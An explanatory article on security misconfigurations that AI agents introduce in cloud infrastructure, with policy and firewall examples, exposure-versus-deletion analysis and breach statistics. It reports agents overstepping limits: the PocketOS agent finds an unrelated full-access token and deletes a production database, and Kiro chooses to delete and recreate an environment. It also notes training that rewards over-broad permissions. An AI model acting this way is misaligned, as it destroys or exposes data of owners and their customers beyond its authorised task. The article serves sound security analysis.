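# Security misconfigurations introduced by AI agents operating cloud infrastructure

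## Cloud settings, roles and the agents that change them

A security misconfiguration is a setting that leaves a computer system less secure than its owner intends or its purpose requires. In cloud computing, where companies rent servers and storage over the internet, the most important settings control access, such as which files strangers can download, which addresses can connect to a server, and which programs can read a database. Until recently, people wrote nearly all of these settings. AI agents, which are models that take actions through tools such as a command line, now write many of them, and some products also let agents apply them. A misconfiguration in these settings causes an exposure, which means that someone can reach data or systems they should not. Unlike a deletion, an exposure does not stop anything from working, so the owner may not notice it.

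### What the customer controls

In *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, Mell and Grance describe the cloud as on-demand network access to "a shared pool of configurable computing resources". These resources include virtual servers, databases, networks and storage containers, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google call buckets. A customer can create a bucket within seconds, and somebody then has to configure who may read it.

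Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services, and the customer secures what it puts there. The customer has fewer duties when AWS manages more of the service, but is always responsible for permissions. On a rented virtual server, the customer patches the operating system and sets the firewall rules, which control which network addresses may connect to which ports (AWS groups these rules in "security groups"). For a managed storage service, AWS also runs the operating system, while the customer manages the data, encryption options and permissions.

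Permissions usually belong to a role, which a person, a program or an agent can act under. An agent that works in a cloud account acts under one role and may also write others.

### How a change reaches a live system

Every change to a cloud system ends as a call to the provider's programming interface (API). People make those calls by three routes. They can click through the provider's web console. They can type a command, such as this one, which opens a port on a server to the whole internet:

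```
aws ec2 authorize-security-group-ingress \
  --group-id sg-0123456789abcdef0 \
  --protocol tcp --port 22 --cidr 0.0.0.0/0
```

The port is open moments after the engineer presses Enter, and no colleague has seen the command.

The slower route is infrastructure as code (IaC), in which a tool creates cloud resources from files that describe them. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, is a widely used IaC tool. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* explains that the files describe the end state the engineer wants. Terraform compares that state with its record of what already exists, works out the difference and makes the API calls.

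An engineer writes the file and can run a validation command on it. Terraform then produces a plan, a list of everything it would create, update or destroy. In a team, according to HashiCorp's *Core Terraform Workflow Overview*, colleagues read the plan alongside the pull request, the proposed change to the shared code. After they accept it, the team checks a second plan, because somebody may have altered the system by hand since the first. Terraform applies the change once a person types "yes". The `-auto-approve` option skips this confirmation, and automated pipelines often use it.

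None of the automatic steps tests whether a setting is safe. HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* describes validation as checking that a configuration is "syntactically valid and internally consistent", which means, for example, that the names exist and the values are of the right type. A rule that opens a server to the whole internet passes. The plan does show the rule, but as an ordinary addition. HashiCorp's sample run ends with the line "1 added, 0 changed, 0 destroyed", and a run that made a customer database public could end with the same line. A reviewer who looks mainly for deletions will find nothing to object to, so the safety of this route depends on someone reading the plan line by line.

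### Three misconfigurations, line by line

Suppose a company keeps reports in an AWS bucket named `example-reports`, and a program reads them under a role named `report-reader`. The bucket has a policy, a short text that grants access. Here is a policy statement that makes the bucket public, followed by a safe one.

```
# Readable by everyone
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
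  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
}

# Readable by one role
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/report-reader" },
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
}
```

"Effect" grants the access, "Action" limits it to downloading, and "Resource" covers every file in the bucket. Only "Principal", which sets who gets access, differs. An asterisk there means anyone on the internet, with or without an AWS account. A stranger could then download any report whose address they know. Listing the file names takes a separate permission, but names like `2026-11.pdf` are easy to guess. AWS also has a switch called Block Public Access, which is on by default for new buckets and overrides a public policy. To make a new bucket public, an agent therefore has to turn off this switch as well as add the public policy. If it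 tries to add the policy first and gets an "access denied" error, turning off the switch is the obvious next step.

The firewall example is in Terraform.

```
# Remote login from anywhere
resource "aws_vpc_security_group_ingress_rule" "ssh" {
  security_group_id = aws_security_group.app.id
  ip_protocol       = "tcp"
  from_port         = 22
  to_port           = 22
  cidr_ipv4         = "0.0.0.0/0"
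}

# Remote login from the office: the same rule, with this last line
  cidr_ipv4         = "203.0.113.16/28"
```

The first line inside the block names the security group, which determines which servers the rule covers. The next three allow connections to port 22, where servers normally accept remote logins over the SSH protocol. The last line gives the addresses that may connect. `0.0.0.0/0` covers all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet addressing system, while the office range covers 16. With the open rule, anyone can reach the login service and try to get in, but they still need a key, a password or a flaw in the login software to succeed.

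The last example is the policy of the `report-reader` role itself.

```
# Every action on every resource
{ "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "*", "Resource": "*" }

# Downloads from one bucket
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-reports/*"
}
```

The difference between the two versions is easy to miss because the program can do its job under either. The broad version lets anyone who controls the program or steals its credentials read every database in the account, create new users and change the other two settings above. The narrow version limits that person to the reports.

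A narrow role follows the principle of least privilege, which is to grant only the permissions a task needs. A role that permits more is over-broad. The principle is simple to apply to a program that does one thing, but much harder to apply to an agent whose next task isn't known in advance. A ready-made policy that AWS offers for its own operations agent illustrates this difficulty. The first version of AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), dated 23 June, allowed ten named actions, including changing a database's settings and updating a running service. On 19 August, AWS replaced the list with permission for everything except nine families of identity and account services, from which it allowed only a few harmless lookups.

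*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) quotes AWS's guide, which describes the role as only an upper limit on the agent's permissions. When an operator approves an action, the agent receives temporary credentials with a second policy that covers just that operation and its target, and AWS permits only what both policies allow. So although the August text looks over-broad on its own, the agent may be able to do far less at a given moment than the role allows, provided the second policy works as described.

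### What a scanner counts

Terraform's own checks don't cover security, so many teams add a scanner, a program such as Checkov, Trivy or KICS that checks infrastructure code against a list of security rules. The scanner breaks the file into resources and their settings, then runs the rules for each resource's type. In the firewall example, it reports one finding, meaning one rule violation, if the port range includes 22 and the address range is `0.0.0.0/0`.

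Scanner findings differ in how much risk they pose. A bucket that doesn't log who accesses it is one finding, and so is a database open to the internet. The missing log doesn't let anyone in, although it would make a theft harder to investigate. Some scanners assign a severity to each rule, but a simple count of findings treats the two alike. Scanners also report intentional settings, such as public read access to a bucket that serves pictures for a public website. They can miss real mistakes too. If the engineer had granted `report-reader` access to the payroll bucket by mistake, a general rule would not catch it, because the policy would still be narrow and well formed.

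Researchers often divide the number of findings in a file by the number of resources to get the finding density. This accounts for the file's length but not for the severity of its findings. A file with 20 resources and ten missing log settings has a density of 0.5, and so does a file with two resources and one finding, a public database. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) is similarly cautious about "smells", patterns in infrastructure code that suggest wasted resources, and treats a detected smell as an indicator of waste, not as a measurement of it.

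Scanners of this kind also need a file to read, and the one-line command that opened port 22 doesn't leave one. Other tools inspect live accounts, but they can report the port only after it has opened.

### Three ways an agent takes part

An agent can write code that a person applies. Barrak and colleagues counted infrastructure pull requests on GitHub with traces of an AI agent and found fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. Most came from developers' own accounts, with the agent visible only in the commit records, so the true number is probably higher. Vendors support this way of working. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server is now generally available* describes a server that lets an assistant generate Terraform from a company's approved components and explain a plan in ordinary language. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside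 tools.) All the review steps remain, but a hurried reviewer may now read the assistant's explanation instead of the plan itself.

An agent can also give advice that a person follows. Gemini Cloud Assist, the assistant built into Google Cloud's console, suggests roles and drafts commands, Terraform and access policies in a chat. It can also investigate alerts in the background without changing anything in the customer's systems, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Cloud Assist release notes*. In August 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits tested other chatbots by asking for infrastructure code as a beginner might, in *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster*. When asked for a Windows server on Microsoft's cloud, both ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet supplied Terraform with an administrator password written into it, though Claude added a reminder to change it. The firm worried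 that the people least able to spot such a problem are the most likely to paste the answer, and that concern does not depend on these particular models, which are long out of date.

Finally, an agent can change the live system itself. The large providers all sold or previewed products for this in 2026. On 6 May AWS (2026) released the AWS MCP Server, which lets a coding agent call any AWS API, more than 15,000 operations by AWS's count, with the engineer's own credentials. The agent can therefore do whatever the engineer can, unless an administrator restricts the server, for example to read-only actions. In its launch post, AWS writes that agents without such tooling tend to choose the command line over infrastructure code and produce access policies "far broader than necessary". AWS gave no figures and was presenting a product meant to help, so this is weak evidence about how often it happens.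 If AWS is right, these agents tend to make changes that leave no pull request to review and no file to scan.

Google's counterpart is a set of more than 50 MCP servers. Their uses include creating and retiring resources as demand changes, according to Nagarajan and Gong in *50+ fully managed MCP servers now available for Google Cloud services*.

The other products are operations agents, which investigate faults and then repair them. AWS DevOps Agent, since renamed AWS Ops Agent, gained the ability to make changes on 25 August, according to AWS's *What's new*. The feature is off by default. AWS says the agent proposes the exact operation, its target and the steps to undo it, and runs nothing until a person approves. Some operations are blocked even with approval, including deletions and any operation that passes a role to another service. Takayama tested the feature by removing a firewall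 rule that a database needed and asking the agent to restore it. The agent could not, because opening a port was not on AWS's list of supported actions. Such limits prevent some exposures but also block some legitimate repairs. In a second test, the agent did repair a missing network route.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can run almost any command that an engineer could type, and Microsoft's examples include the command that grants someone a role. The agent starts with read-only access, so a customer has to grant it the power to change anything. It never runs delete commands or touches the service that stores keys and passwords. These blocks prevent much of what could destroy a system, but they wouldn't stop the agent from assigning an overly broad role if its own permissions allowed it.

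The agent's mode determines whether a person sees that assignment first. In Review mode, the agent waits for an administrator to press "Approve", while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and makes it the general default. However, incident response plans and scheduled tasks each have their own setting, which overrides the general one and defaults to Autonomous.

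## How exposure differs from destruction

A destructive action deletes data or stops a system from working. If an agent deletes the `example-reports` bucket by mistake, the program that reads the reports fails at its next run, and someone looks for the cause. Making the same bucket public is an exposure. Some of the best-known accidents with agents in cloud systems have been destructive, and some vendor limits, such as Microsoft's ban on delete commands, address that danger. It is less clear how far the same lessons and limits apply to exposures.

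### Two deletions and the dispute over each

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in parts of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows their spending. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineer using them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, although AWS normally asks for one.

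Amazon, which owns AWS, published a rebuttal blaming the outage on a "misconfigured role" and saying that any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same thing. It also stressed that the event was small, affecting one service in one of 39 regions and prompting no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

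The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. The role allowed a deletion it should not have, and Kiro, by the newspaper's account, chose to make it. Amazon's rebuttal doesn't discuss that choice. Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) also identifies permissions as the main problem, and adds that an agent acts on them without the hesitation that might stop a person. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which would help whichever side is right about the cause.

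The other deletion happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. A single API call deleted the production database and the backups stored with it, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. When customers arrived to collect cars the next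 morning, the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Crane blames Cursor, whose advertised guardrails didn't stop the deletion, and Railway, whose interface asked for no confirmation. Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the request carried a valid token, so the system treated it like any other request. Crane also writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the broadest kind was the easiest to create. Crane's complaint is overstated, but it has some merit because none of these tokens limits its holder to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

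When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model composes such an explanation after the event, and it may not reflect what led to the action. The answer therefore deserves less weight than it gets from a security executive quoted in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, who calls it revealing. The token's excessive powers are much better established, since both companies describe them. Railway eventually recovered the data and now holds every deletion for 48 hours so customers can undo it.

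### An intrusion through a public bucket

On 28 November 2025, an intruder found working credentials in storage buckets that a company had left public. In *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, Brucato and Clark (2026) describe the attack, which their employer, the security firm Sysdig, observed. The credentials had limited powers, but an over-broad role elsewhere in the account let the intruder gain administrator access within eight minutes. The intruder then copied stored passwords, logs and internal files, and ran AI models and an expensive server at the company's cost.

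Brucato and Clark infer that the attacker used AI. They base this on the speed and style of the code, and on references to accounts and a code repository that appear to be invented, as details in model output sometimes are. They do not report that an agent had opened the buckets or written the role. The case is therefore evidence of the harm an exposure can lead to once somebody finds it, but not of how often agents create exposures.

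In a statement printed in Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes*, AWS blamed the customer's misconfigured buckets and said that its own services had "operated as designed". That is accurate, and it is also why exposures are hard to spot. The buckets' settings allowed strangers to read the files, so nothing malfunctioned that could have set off an alarm.

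### Five differences

Owners usually notice a deletion quickly. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. A public bucket may go unnoticed for months. For *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), Izhikevich, Savage and colleagues set up 232 public AWS buckets with fake sensitive files in 2022, and AWS warned them about four. They traced the AWS reports in their second experiment to people who had come across the buckets, not to automatic checks. Owners may also leave a bucket public after being warned. In *Stratosphere* (2023), a study of open cloud storage, researchers told ten owners that their public buckets held likely sensitive files. Six replied, and five of the buckets stayed public.

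Owners of exposed data often don't know whether anyone accessed it. According to SecurityWeek, they usually say, "We have no reason to believe that any third party accessed the data." This may be true, but if an owner kept no access log, the data could have been stolen without their knowledge.

Exposure also does no harm until someone else uses it, whereas the agent at PocketOS caused the loss by itself. Izhikevich and colleagues gave some public buckets names that no common search tool would try, and nobody downloaded anything from them in six months. The harm from an exposure therefore depends partly on luck, and an agent can make the same mistake many times before anyone exploits it.

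Exposure and destruction differ in what an owner can undo. An owner can make a public bucket private again with a single command, but cannot retrieve the copies that strangers have taken. A deletion may be final, but the data can still be restored from a copy, as it was at PocketOS. Some disclosures can be partly remedied. An owner can replace a leaked password, ideally before anyone uses it, but cannot replace a leaked medical history.

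Exposures often harm customers. *Stratosphere* describes nine of its ten cases individually, and in seven of those nine the files or keys belonged to customers or other outsiders. One travel agency had left more than 8,000 travel documents open, including passports. This difference from destruction is less sharp than the others, because the car-rental firms that used PocketOS were also harmed by a mistake they had no part in. But Crane's own business stopped along with theirs, which gave him a strong reason to repair the damage at once. An owner who exposes other people's passports may lose nothing that day, and the people in the files cannot see or change the setting.

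Finally, exposure and destruction need different safeguards. Backups and undo periods protect against deletion, but they do not help once someone else has a copy of the data. Useful measures against exposure restrict who can reach the data or quickly detect that the restriction is gone. AWS's Block Public Access is one example. Railway also lets an administrator stop other team members from giving a service a public address, a control that Abdelwahab lists separately from Railway's undo features. Human approval can prevent both harms if the reviewer recognises the dangerous line.

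### How long an exposure goes unfound

Since an exposure needs a second party, the danger depends on whether the owner fixes it before a stranger finds it. A simple model gives a sense of the odds. Let *t* be the average time until somebody finds an exposed system and *T* the time until the owner fixes it, and assume that discovery is equally likely in every hour. Divide *T* into *n* short slices. The chance of discovery in one slice is about *T*/(*nt*), so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *T*/(*nt*))ⁿ. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−*T*/*t*). The chance that somebody finds the system before the fix is the remainder:

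P = 1 − exp(−*T*/*t*)

If *t* is one day, a fix after two hours leaves an 8% chance of discovery, and a fix after three days leaves 95%. Working faster helps most when *T* is well below *t*. Cutting the time to fix from two hours to one halves the risk, to about 4%, but cutting it from three days to a day and a half only lowers the risk to 78%. Railway's 48-hour undo period would be a poor remedy for exposure, because with *t* at one day the chance of discovery within 48 hours is 86%.

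Researchers can measure *t* with honeypots, decoy systems that they leave open on purpose and watch. The most useful measurements are in *Observing Attacks Against Hundreds of Exposed Services in Public Clouds*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team ran 320 decoys in July and August 2021, divided evenly among four kinds of service. All had some accounts with weak passwords, such as "admin" for the user "admin". The team recorded how long it took an attacker to log in to each decoy. The table applies the formula to the averages of these times, and to the average time before someone first downloaded a file from the public buckets of Izhikevich and colleagues.

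| Exposed system | Average time *t* | Chance of a break-in or download before a fix after 2 hours | Before a fix after 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote login (SSH), weak password | 3.1 hours | 48% | over 99% |
| Postgres database, weak password | 8.5 hours | 21% | over 99% |
| Remote desktop, weak password | 11.1 hours | 16% | over 99% |
| File sharing (Samba), weak password | 41 hours | 5% | 82% |
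| Public AWS bucket | 78 days | 0.1% | 4% |

Using the four averages, the formula predicts that attackers would get into 82% of the decoys within a day, close to the 80% that Unit 42 observed. Its weak point is that it assumes discoveries are independent. One attacker broke into 96% of the 80 Postgres decoys within 30 seconds, so a company that repeats the same mistake across many servers can lose nearly all of them at once.

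These times also depend on the weak passwords. An SSH port that is open to the world but accepts only a strong key would take far longer to break into, though it would draw the same attempts. In a network run by APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, a decoy at the University of Dhaka was first attacked in under an hour. APNIC's *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026) counts 63,247 hits, only fourteen of which led to an attempt to download malware.

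Two other tests give similar or shorter times for databases, although each time comes from a single decoy. Dark Reading's *Misconfigured Databases Targeted Hours After Deployment* reports that in 2020, strangers first reached an open Elasticsearch database about eight and a half hours after researchers set it up. In 2026, the security firm Varonis put a MySQL database on Google's cloud with the password "password". Varonis' *MyBait* records the first login attempts within eight minutes and a successful one within hours. Nobody got into the same decoy on AWS or Azure. One day is therefore a generous value of *t* for a weakly protected database or remote login.

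Buckets go much longer before anyone downloads from them, because an attacker has to guess the name. Someone listed the files in the first of Izhikevich's buckets, `walmartdownload`, within 40 minutes, but the first download from any bucket came after 27 days. The average time to a first download, 78 days, is probably too low for public buckets generally, since some had no download in the six months. On the other hand, buckets named after companies drew far more visitors than those with random names, and companies tend to name buckets after themselves. A single download can also do great harm, depending on what the bucket contains. In a second experiment, Izhikevich and colleagues left login details for another server in each bucket, and eight visitors tried to use them.

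Most of these measurements are several years old. If attackers now use AI to search for open systems as well as to exploit them, *t* has probably fallen. The time between discovery and serious harm may have fallen too. In the Sysdig case, the eight minutes began when the intruder took the credentials, so an owner has almost no chance to respond after that point.

### Where the two kinds of harm meet

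An over-broad role harms nobody until a person or program misuses it, and that misuse can expose data or destroy it. The administrator role in the Sysdig case let an intruder copy data and would also have let the intruder delete it. At AWS and PocketOS, excessive permissions led to deletion with no intruder involved. Both incidents began with the same kind of security misconfiguration as the asterisks in the `report-reader` policy. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage in all three cases, so least privilege helps protect against both exposure and destruction.

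A bucket that the public can write to permits both exposure and destruction. A stranger can overwrite a report, which destroys the original unless the bucket keeps earlier versions. Izhikevich and colleagues let anyone upload to all 112 buckets in their first experiment and saw one attempt to delete a file in six months. More than 100 internet addresses uploaded files, most of them empty. Four of the files were malicious, including one that would give an outsider control of the computer that ran it. The more likely danger may therefore be that someone plants a file for the owner to open, which at first neither leaks nor deletes anything.

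With databases, attackers routinely turn exposure into destruction. Morag (2026), in *MongoDB Ransom Isn’t Back*, found 3,100 MongoDB servers that anyone could open without a password. On 1,416 of them, attackers had already wiped the data and left a ransom note. A backup lets the owner recover the data but leaves the server exposed. Varonis restored its decoy after the first attack, and six hours later a second attacker got in and replaced the first ransom note with another.

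A backup doesn't stop an attacker from publishing stolen data. In the first ransom note Varonis describes, the attacker threatened to publish the data as well as delete it. The query Varonis reproduces fetched only ten rows from each table, so the attacker may not have had a full copy, but a victim without detailed logs couldn't have known that.

### Whether tests and rewards overlook exposure

Arguably, agents will learn to avoid breaking things more readily than exposing them. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, and they often use automatic tests to judge success. A test of the reports program checks that it can download a report. If the agent's policy is too narrow, the download fails and the agent loses the reward, but a policy with an asterisk in every field passes. This training penalises missing permissions but not unnecessary ones. Something similar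 happens in ordinary use, when an agent keeps changing settings until the error messages stop.

A developer can also test that access is denied when it should be. For example, a test can request a report without credentials and fail if the report arrives. Rewards can depend on more than task success, so a scanner's findings can lower them. OpenAI lists changes to its grading among the alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. But someone has to think of each thing that should be impossible. A test for anonymous downloads won't reveal that `report-reader` can also open the payroll bucket.

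The claim that tests catch breakage is also weaker than it sounds. Tests often run on a copy of the system, and the PocketOS agent was working in such a copy when it deleted the real database. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive, who replied that this should not have been possible and that "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how agents behave. The failure of the live service revealed the damage. The argument is strongest for everyday faults inside the system under test, where a missing permission causes an error and an extra one doesn't. How much this difference affects what agents write would have to be measured.

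### What developers' system cards measure

A system card describes a model's abilities and risks and is published by its developer at release. Recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic discuss destructive actions explicitly but address exposure mostly indirectly.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra takes "misaligned and potentially destructive actions" significantly less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in realistic browsing and office work. Its examples are unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls. Excessive access is the closest to exposure, but it concerns what the agent itself accesses. An agent could stay within its own permissions and still make payroll records public, and the card's safety overview doesn't report such exposures separately. In OpenAI's simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks,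 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Some of those flags may concern exposures, but the overview doesn't break them down by type.

OpenAI's monitoring of live use has a similar emphasis. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the monitor looks for agents that depart from the user's instructions, for example by opening sensitive information without authorisation or making destructive changes that nobody requested. It can then pause or stop the agent. An exposure could easily escape such a check. If a user asks an agent to share some files with a partner company, and the agent makes the whole bucket public, the agent has arguably done what the user asked.

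Anthropic writes in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Its analysis of the model's internals indicated that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them. This category may include some exposures, since opening a database to the internet can be reckless. But a customer could not learn from a combined rate of reckless and destructive actions how often an agent leaves something open. To measure that, a developer would have to inspect the cloud account after each task and list what a stranger can reach and which permissions the task did not need.

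## What breach statistics say about misconfiguration

Developers don't publish how often their agents leave something open, so this section uses breach statistics instead. Companies that investigate intrusions have counted misconfigurations for years, and their latest figures range from under 4% of all data breaches to 21% of intrusions into Google Cloud, mostly because the companies count different things. None of the figures are broken down by whether a person or an agent made the setting.

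### How intruders enter cloud systems

Google, which sells both cloud services and security products, regularly reports how intruders first got into its customers' cloud systems. Despite its title, Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) covers the second half of 2025. The previous edition, *Cloud Threat Horizons*, covered the first half. The table shows the main ways intruders got in.

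| Entry route | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or missing credentials | 47.1% | 27.2% |
| Misconfiguration | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| Exposed interface | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| Software flaw | 2.9% | 44.5% |

An exposed interface, such as a control panel that anyone on the internet can open, often results from a misconfiguration too. The two rows total 41% in the first half and 26% in the second.

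Google suggests that automatic guardrails have made configuration mistakes harder to exploit, which pushes attackers towards software flaws. That may be right, but the percentages would look much the same if attackers had exploited configuration mistakes as often as before and added more attacks on software flaws. They had a good opportunity to do so in late 2025, when a critical flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites, became public. Within about 48 hours, some attackers were exploiting the flaw to install cryptocurrency miners.

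As a rough check, if the software attacks are left out, misconfiguration accounts for 30% of the remaining incidents in the first half (29.4 ÷ 97.1) and 38% in the second (21.0 ÷ 55.5). Weak or missing credentials account for 49% in both halves, and exposed interfaces fall from 12% to 9%. Guardrails could still have reduced several kinds of intrusion at once, but nobody can tell that from shares alone. Google also cautions that its data come from a subset of observed activity and may not represent all customers.

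The same publication gives a much lower figure from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Misconfiguration was the way in for 7% of the cloud incidents Mandiant handled in the second half of 2025, while identity problems, such as stolen passwords and staff tricked over the phone, accounted for 83% and software flaws for 2%. Mandiant's cases span several cloud providers and online business software such as Salesforce, where the customer has no server firewall to leave open. Its clients have also usually suffered an incident serious enough to hire investigators, whereas Google's own series includes attacks by opportunists who only want free computing power.

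### Verizon's count of all breaches

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers 22,624 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, whether or not they involved the cloud. Verizon is a telecommunications company that also sells security services, and the report's data come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers.

Verizon classifies 1,750 of these breaches, or 8%, as "Miscellaneous Errors". The share was 12% in the 2025 edition and 25% in the 2024 edition. Most of these errors don't involve cloud settings. The most common is misdelivery, which means sending a letter or an email to the wrong person. Misconfiguration comes second, and Verizon defines it as putting a data store on the internet without appropriate access controls. If each breach involves only one error, the second most common type can make up at most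 half of the 1,750, so misconfiguration accounts for no more than 875 breaches, or just under 4% of the dataset.

Verizon has another error type that involves exposed data, the publishing error, in which someone places private data on a server that is already public. Verizon would call it a misconfiguration if an agent opened a bucket of payroll files to the internet, and a publishing error if the agent copied the same files into a public bucket.

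Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* chapter attributed 21% of error breaches to misconfiguration in the 2023 edition and "approximately 10% of breaches" in the 2024 edition. The 2024 figure almost certainly refers to error breaches too, because a tenth of all breaches would have been 40% of error breaches, a steep rise, and the chapter describes a downward trend. If so, misconfiguration caused about 2.5% of all breaches in the 2024 edition.

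Changes between editions also depend heavily on who sends Verizon data. The number of error breaches rose about fivefold in the 2024 edition, which Verizon attributed partly to its partners sharing more cases. For the 2026 edition, it collected far more bulk data on ransomware and extortion campaigns. These campaigns increase the total without adding errors, so the fall from 25% to 8% is poor evidence that people now configure systems more carefully.

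Misconfiguration can also help an intruder who is already inside. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports Verizon's finding that 83% of privilege escalation incidents, in which an intruder gains more access than they started with, involved no software vulnerability. The center, a non-profit that publishes recommended security settings and contributes data to Verizon, takes this to mean that attackers often rely on misconfigurations, excessive permissions and stolen credentials.

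The over-broad role in the Sysdig intrusion is an example of what the center means. But 83% is not the share of cases that involved a misconfiguration, because an intruder who steals an administrator's password may not need a faulty setting. Mandiant's 83% is an unrelated figure about how intruders first got in.

### How common misconfigurations are in live accounts

Breach statistics leave out systems that nobody has broken into yet, but scans of working accounts include these systems and find many weaknesses. In one dataset that Verizon obtained, 37% of organisations had an administrator account without multifactor authentication (a second login step, such as a code from a phone) on a cloud infrastructure service. On Snowflake, an online database service, the figure was only 14%. The year before, attackers had stolen data from many Snowflake customers in a well-publicised campaign, and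 Verizon thinks most customers learned from it.

Another contributor measured how long weaknesses lasted in the cloud accounts of companies that supply other companies. Half of the missing or faulty multifactor authentication settings were fixed within about a month, but it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions. Verizon says this is because everyone agrees what a missing login step looks like, while few teams have time to judge whether a permission is excessive.

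If an owner took eight months to close a public bucket like those of Izhikevich and colleagues, the formula for discovery gives about a 95% chance that somebody would download a file before it was closed. This estimate doesn't apply directly to an over-broad role, because a stranger can use the role only after getting into the account.

Intruder (2026), a company that sells security scanning, compared misconfigurations across AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Misconfigurations were most prevalent on AWS in five of six categories and least prevalent on Google Cloud in four. These differences may not reflect how safe each provider is, because one provider's customers may have older accounts or more complicated systems, and a scanner may have more rules for one provider than for another.

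### Why the figures disagree

| Series | What it counts | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, second half of 2025 | First way into Google Cloud customers' systems | 21% |
| Mandiant, second half of 2025 | First way in, across cloud providers and online software | 7% |
| Verizon, November 2024 to October 2025 | Confirmed breaches of all kinds that an internal error caused | Under 4% |
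| Verizon, scan of live accounts | Organisations with one particular weakness | 37% |

Suppose an agent changes a firewall rule to open a server to the whole internet, and an attacker gets in through a flaw in the server's software. A count of entry routes would record only the software flaw. A count of contributing causes would also record the firewall rule, since the attacker needed both. A scan of live accounts would record the open rule even if no attacker ever came. All three would be correct, but they would lead to different estimates of how much misconfiguration matters.

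The incidents Google reports probably include cases like this. Google says attackers were targeting "unpatched applications and permissive user-defined firewall rules", and it advises customers to block any rule that admits `0.0.0.0/0`. Its percentages add up to 100, so it assigns each incident only one route. Some of the 44.5% attributed to software flaws may therefore also have depended on a misconfiguration.

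Verizon's method has a similar effect because it attributes every breach under Miscellaneous Errors to an insider. If a criminal finds an open database and empties it, the breach has an outside attacker and probably belongs in another category, such as "System Intrusion". Verizon's separate chart of entry routes leaves out error breaches. The misconfigurations that attackers exploit most seriously may therefore be the least likely to appear in Verizon's error figures.

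Exposures that do not lead to a known theft are even harder to count. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if disclosure is confirmed, "not just potential exposure". It notes that security researchers are most often the ones who find misconfigured data stores, and that nobody knows how often someone else has already copied the data. An owner who quietly closes the database and has no access logs lacks the evidence to confirm a disclosure.

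Contributors to Verizon's dataset seem to rarely report exposures whose consequences are unknown. Of its 1,757 error incidents, all but seven are confirmed breaches. If contributors routinely reported such exposures, there would be far more than seven exceptions. The 3,100 open MongoDB servers in Morag's study outnumber all the errors in Verizon's year of data.

A falling share can also hide a rising number. Here is an example with invented figures.

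| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All intrusions | 100 | 200 |
| Intrusions through a misconfiguration | 30 | 42 |
| Misconfiguration's share | 30% | 21% |

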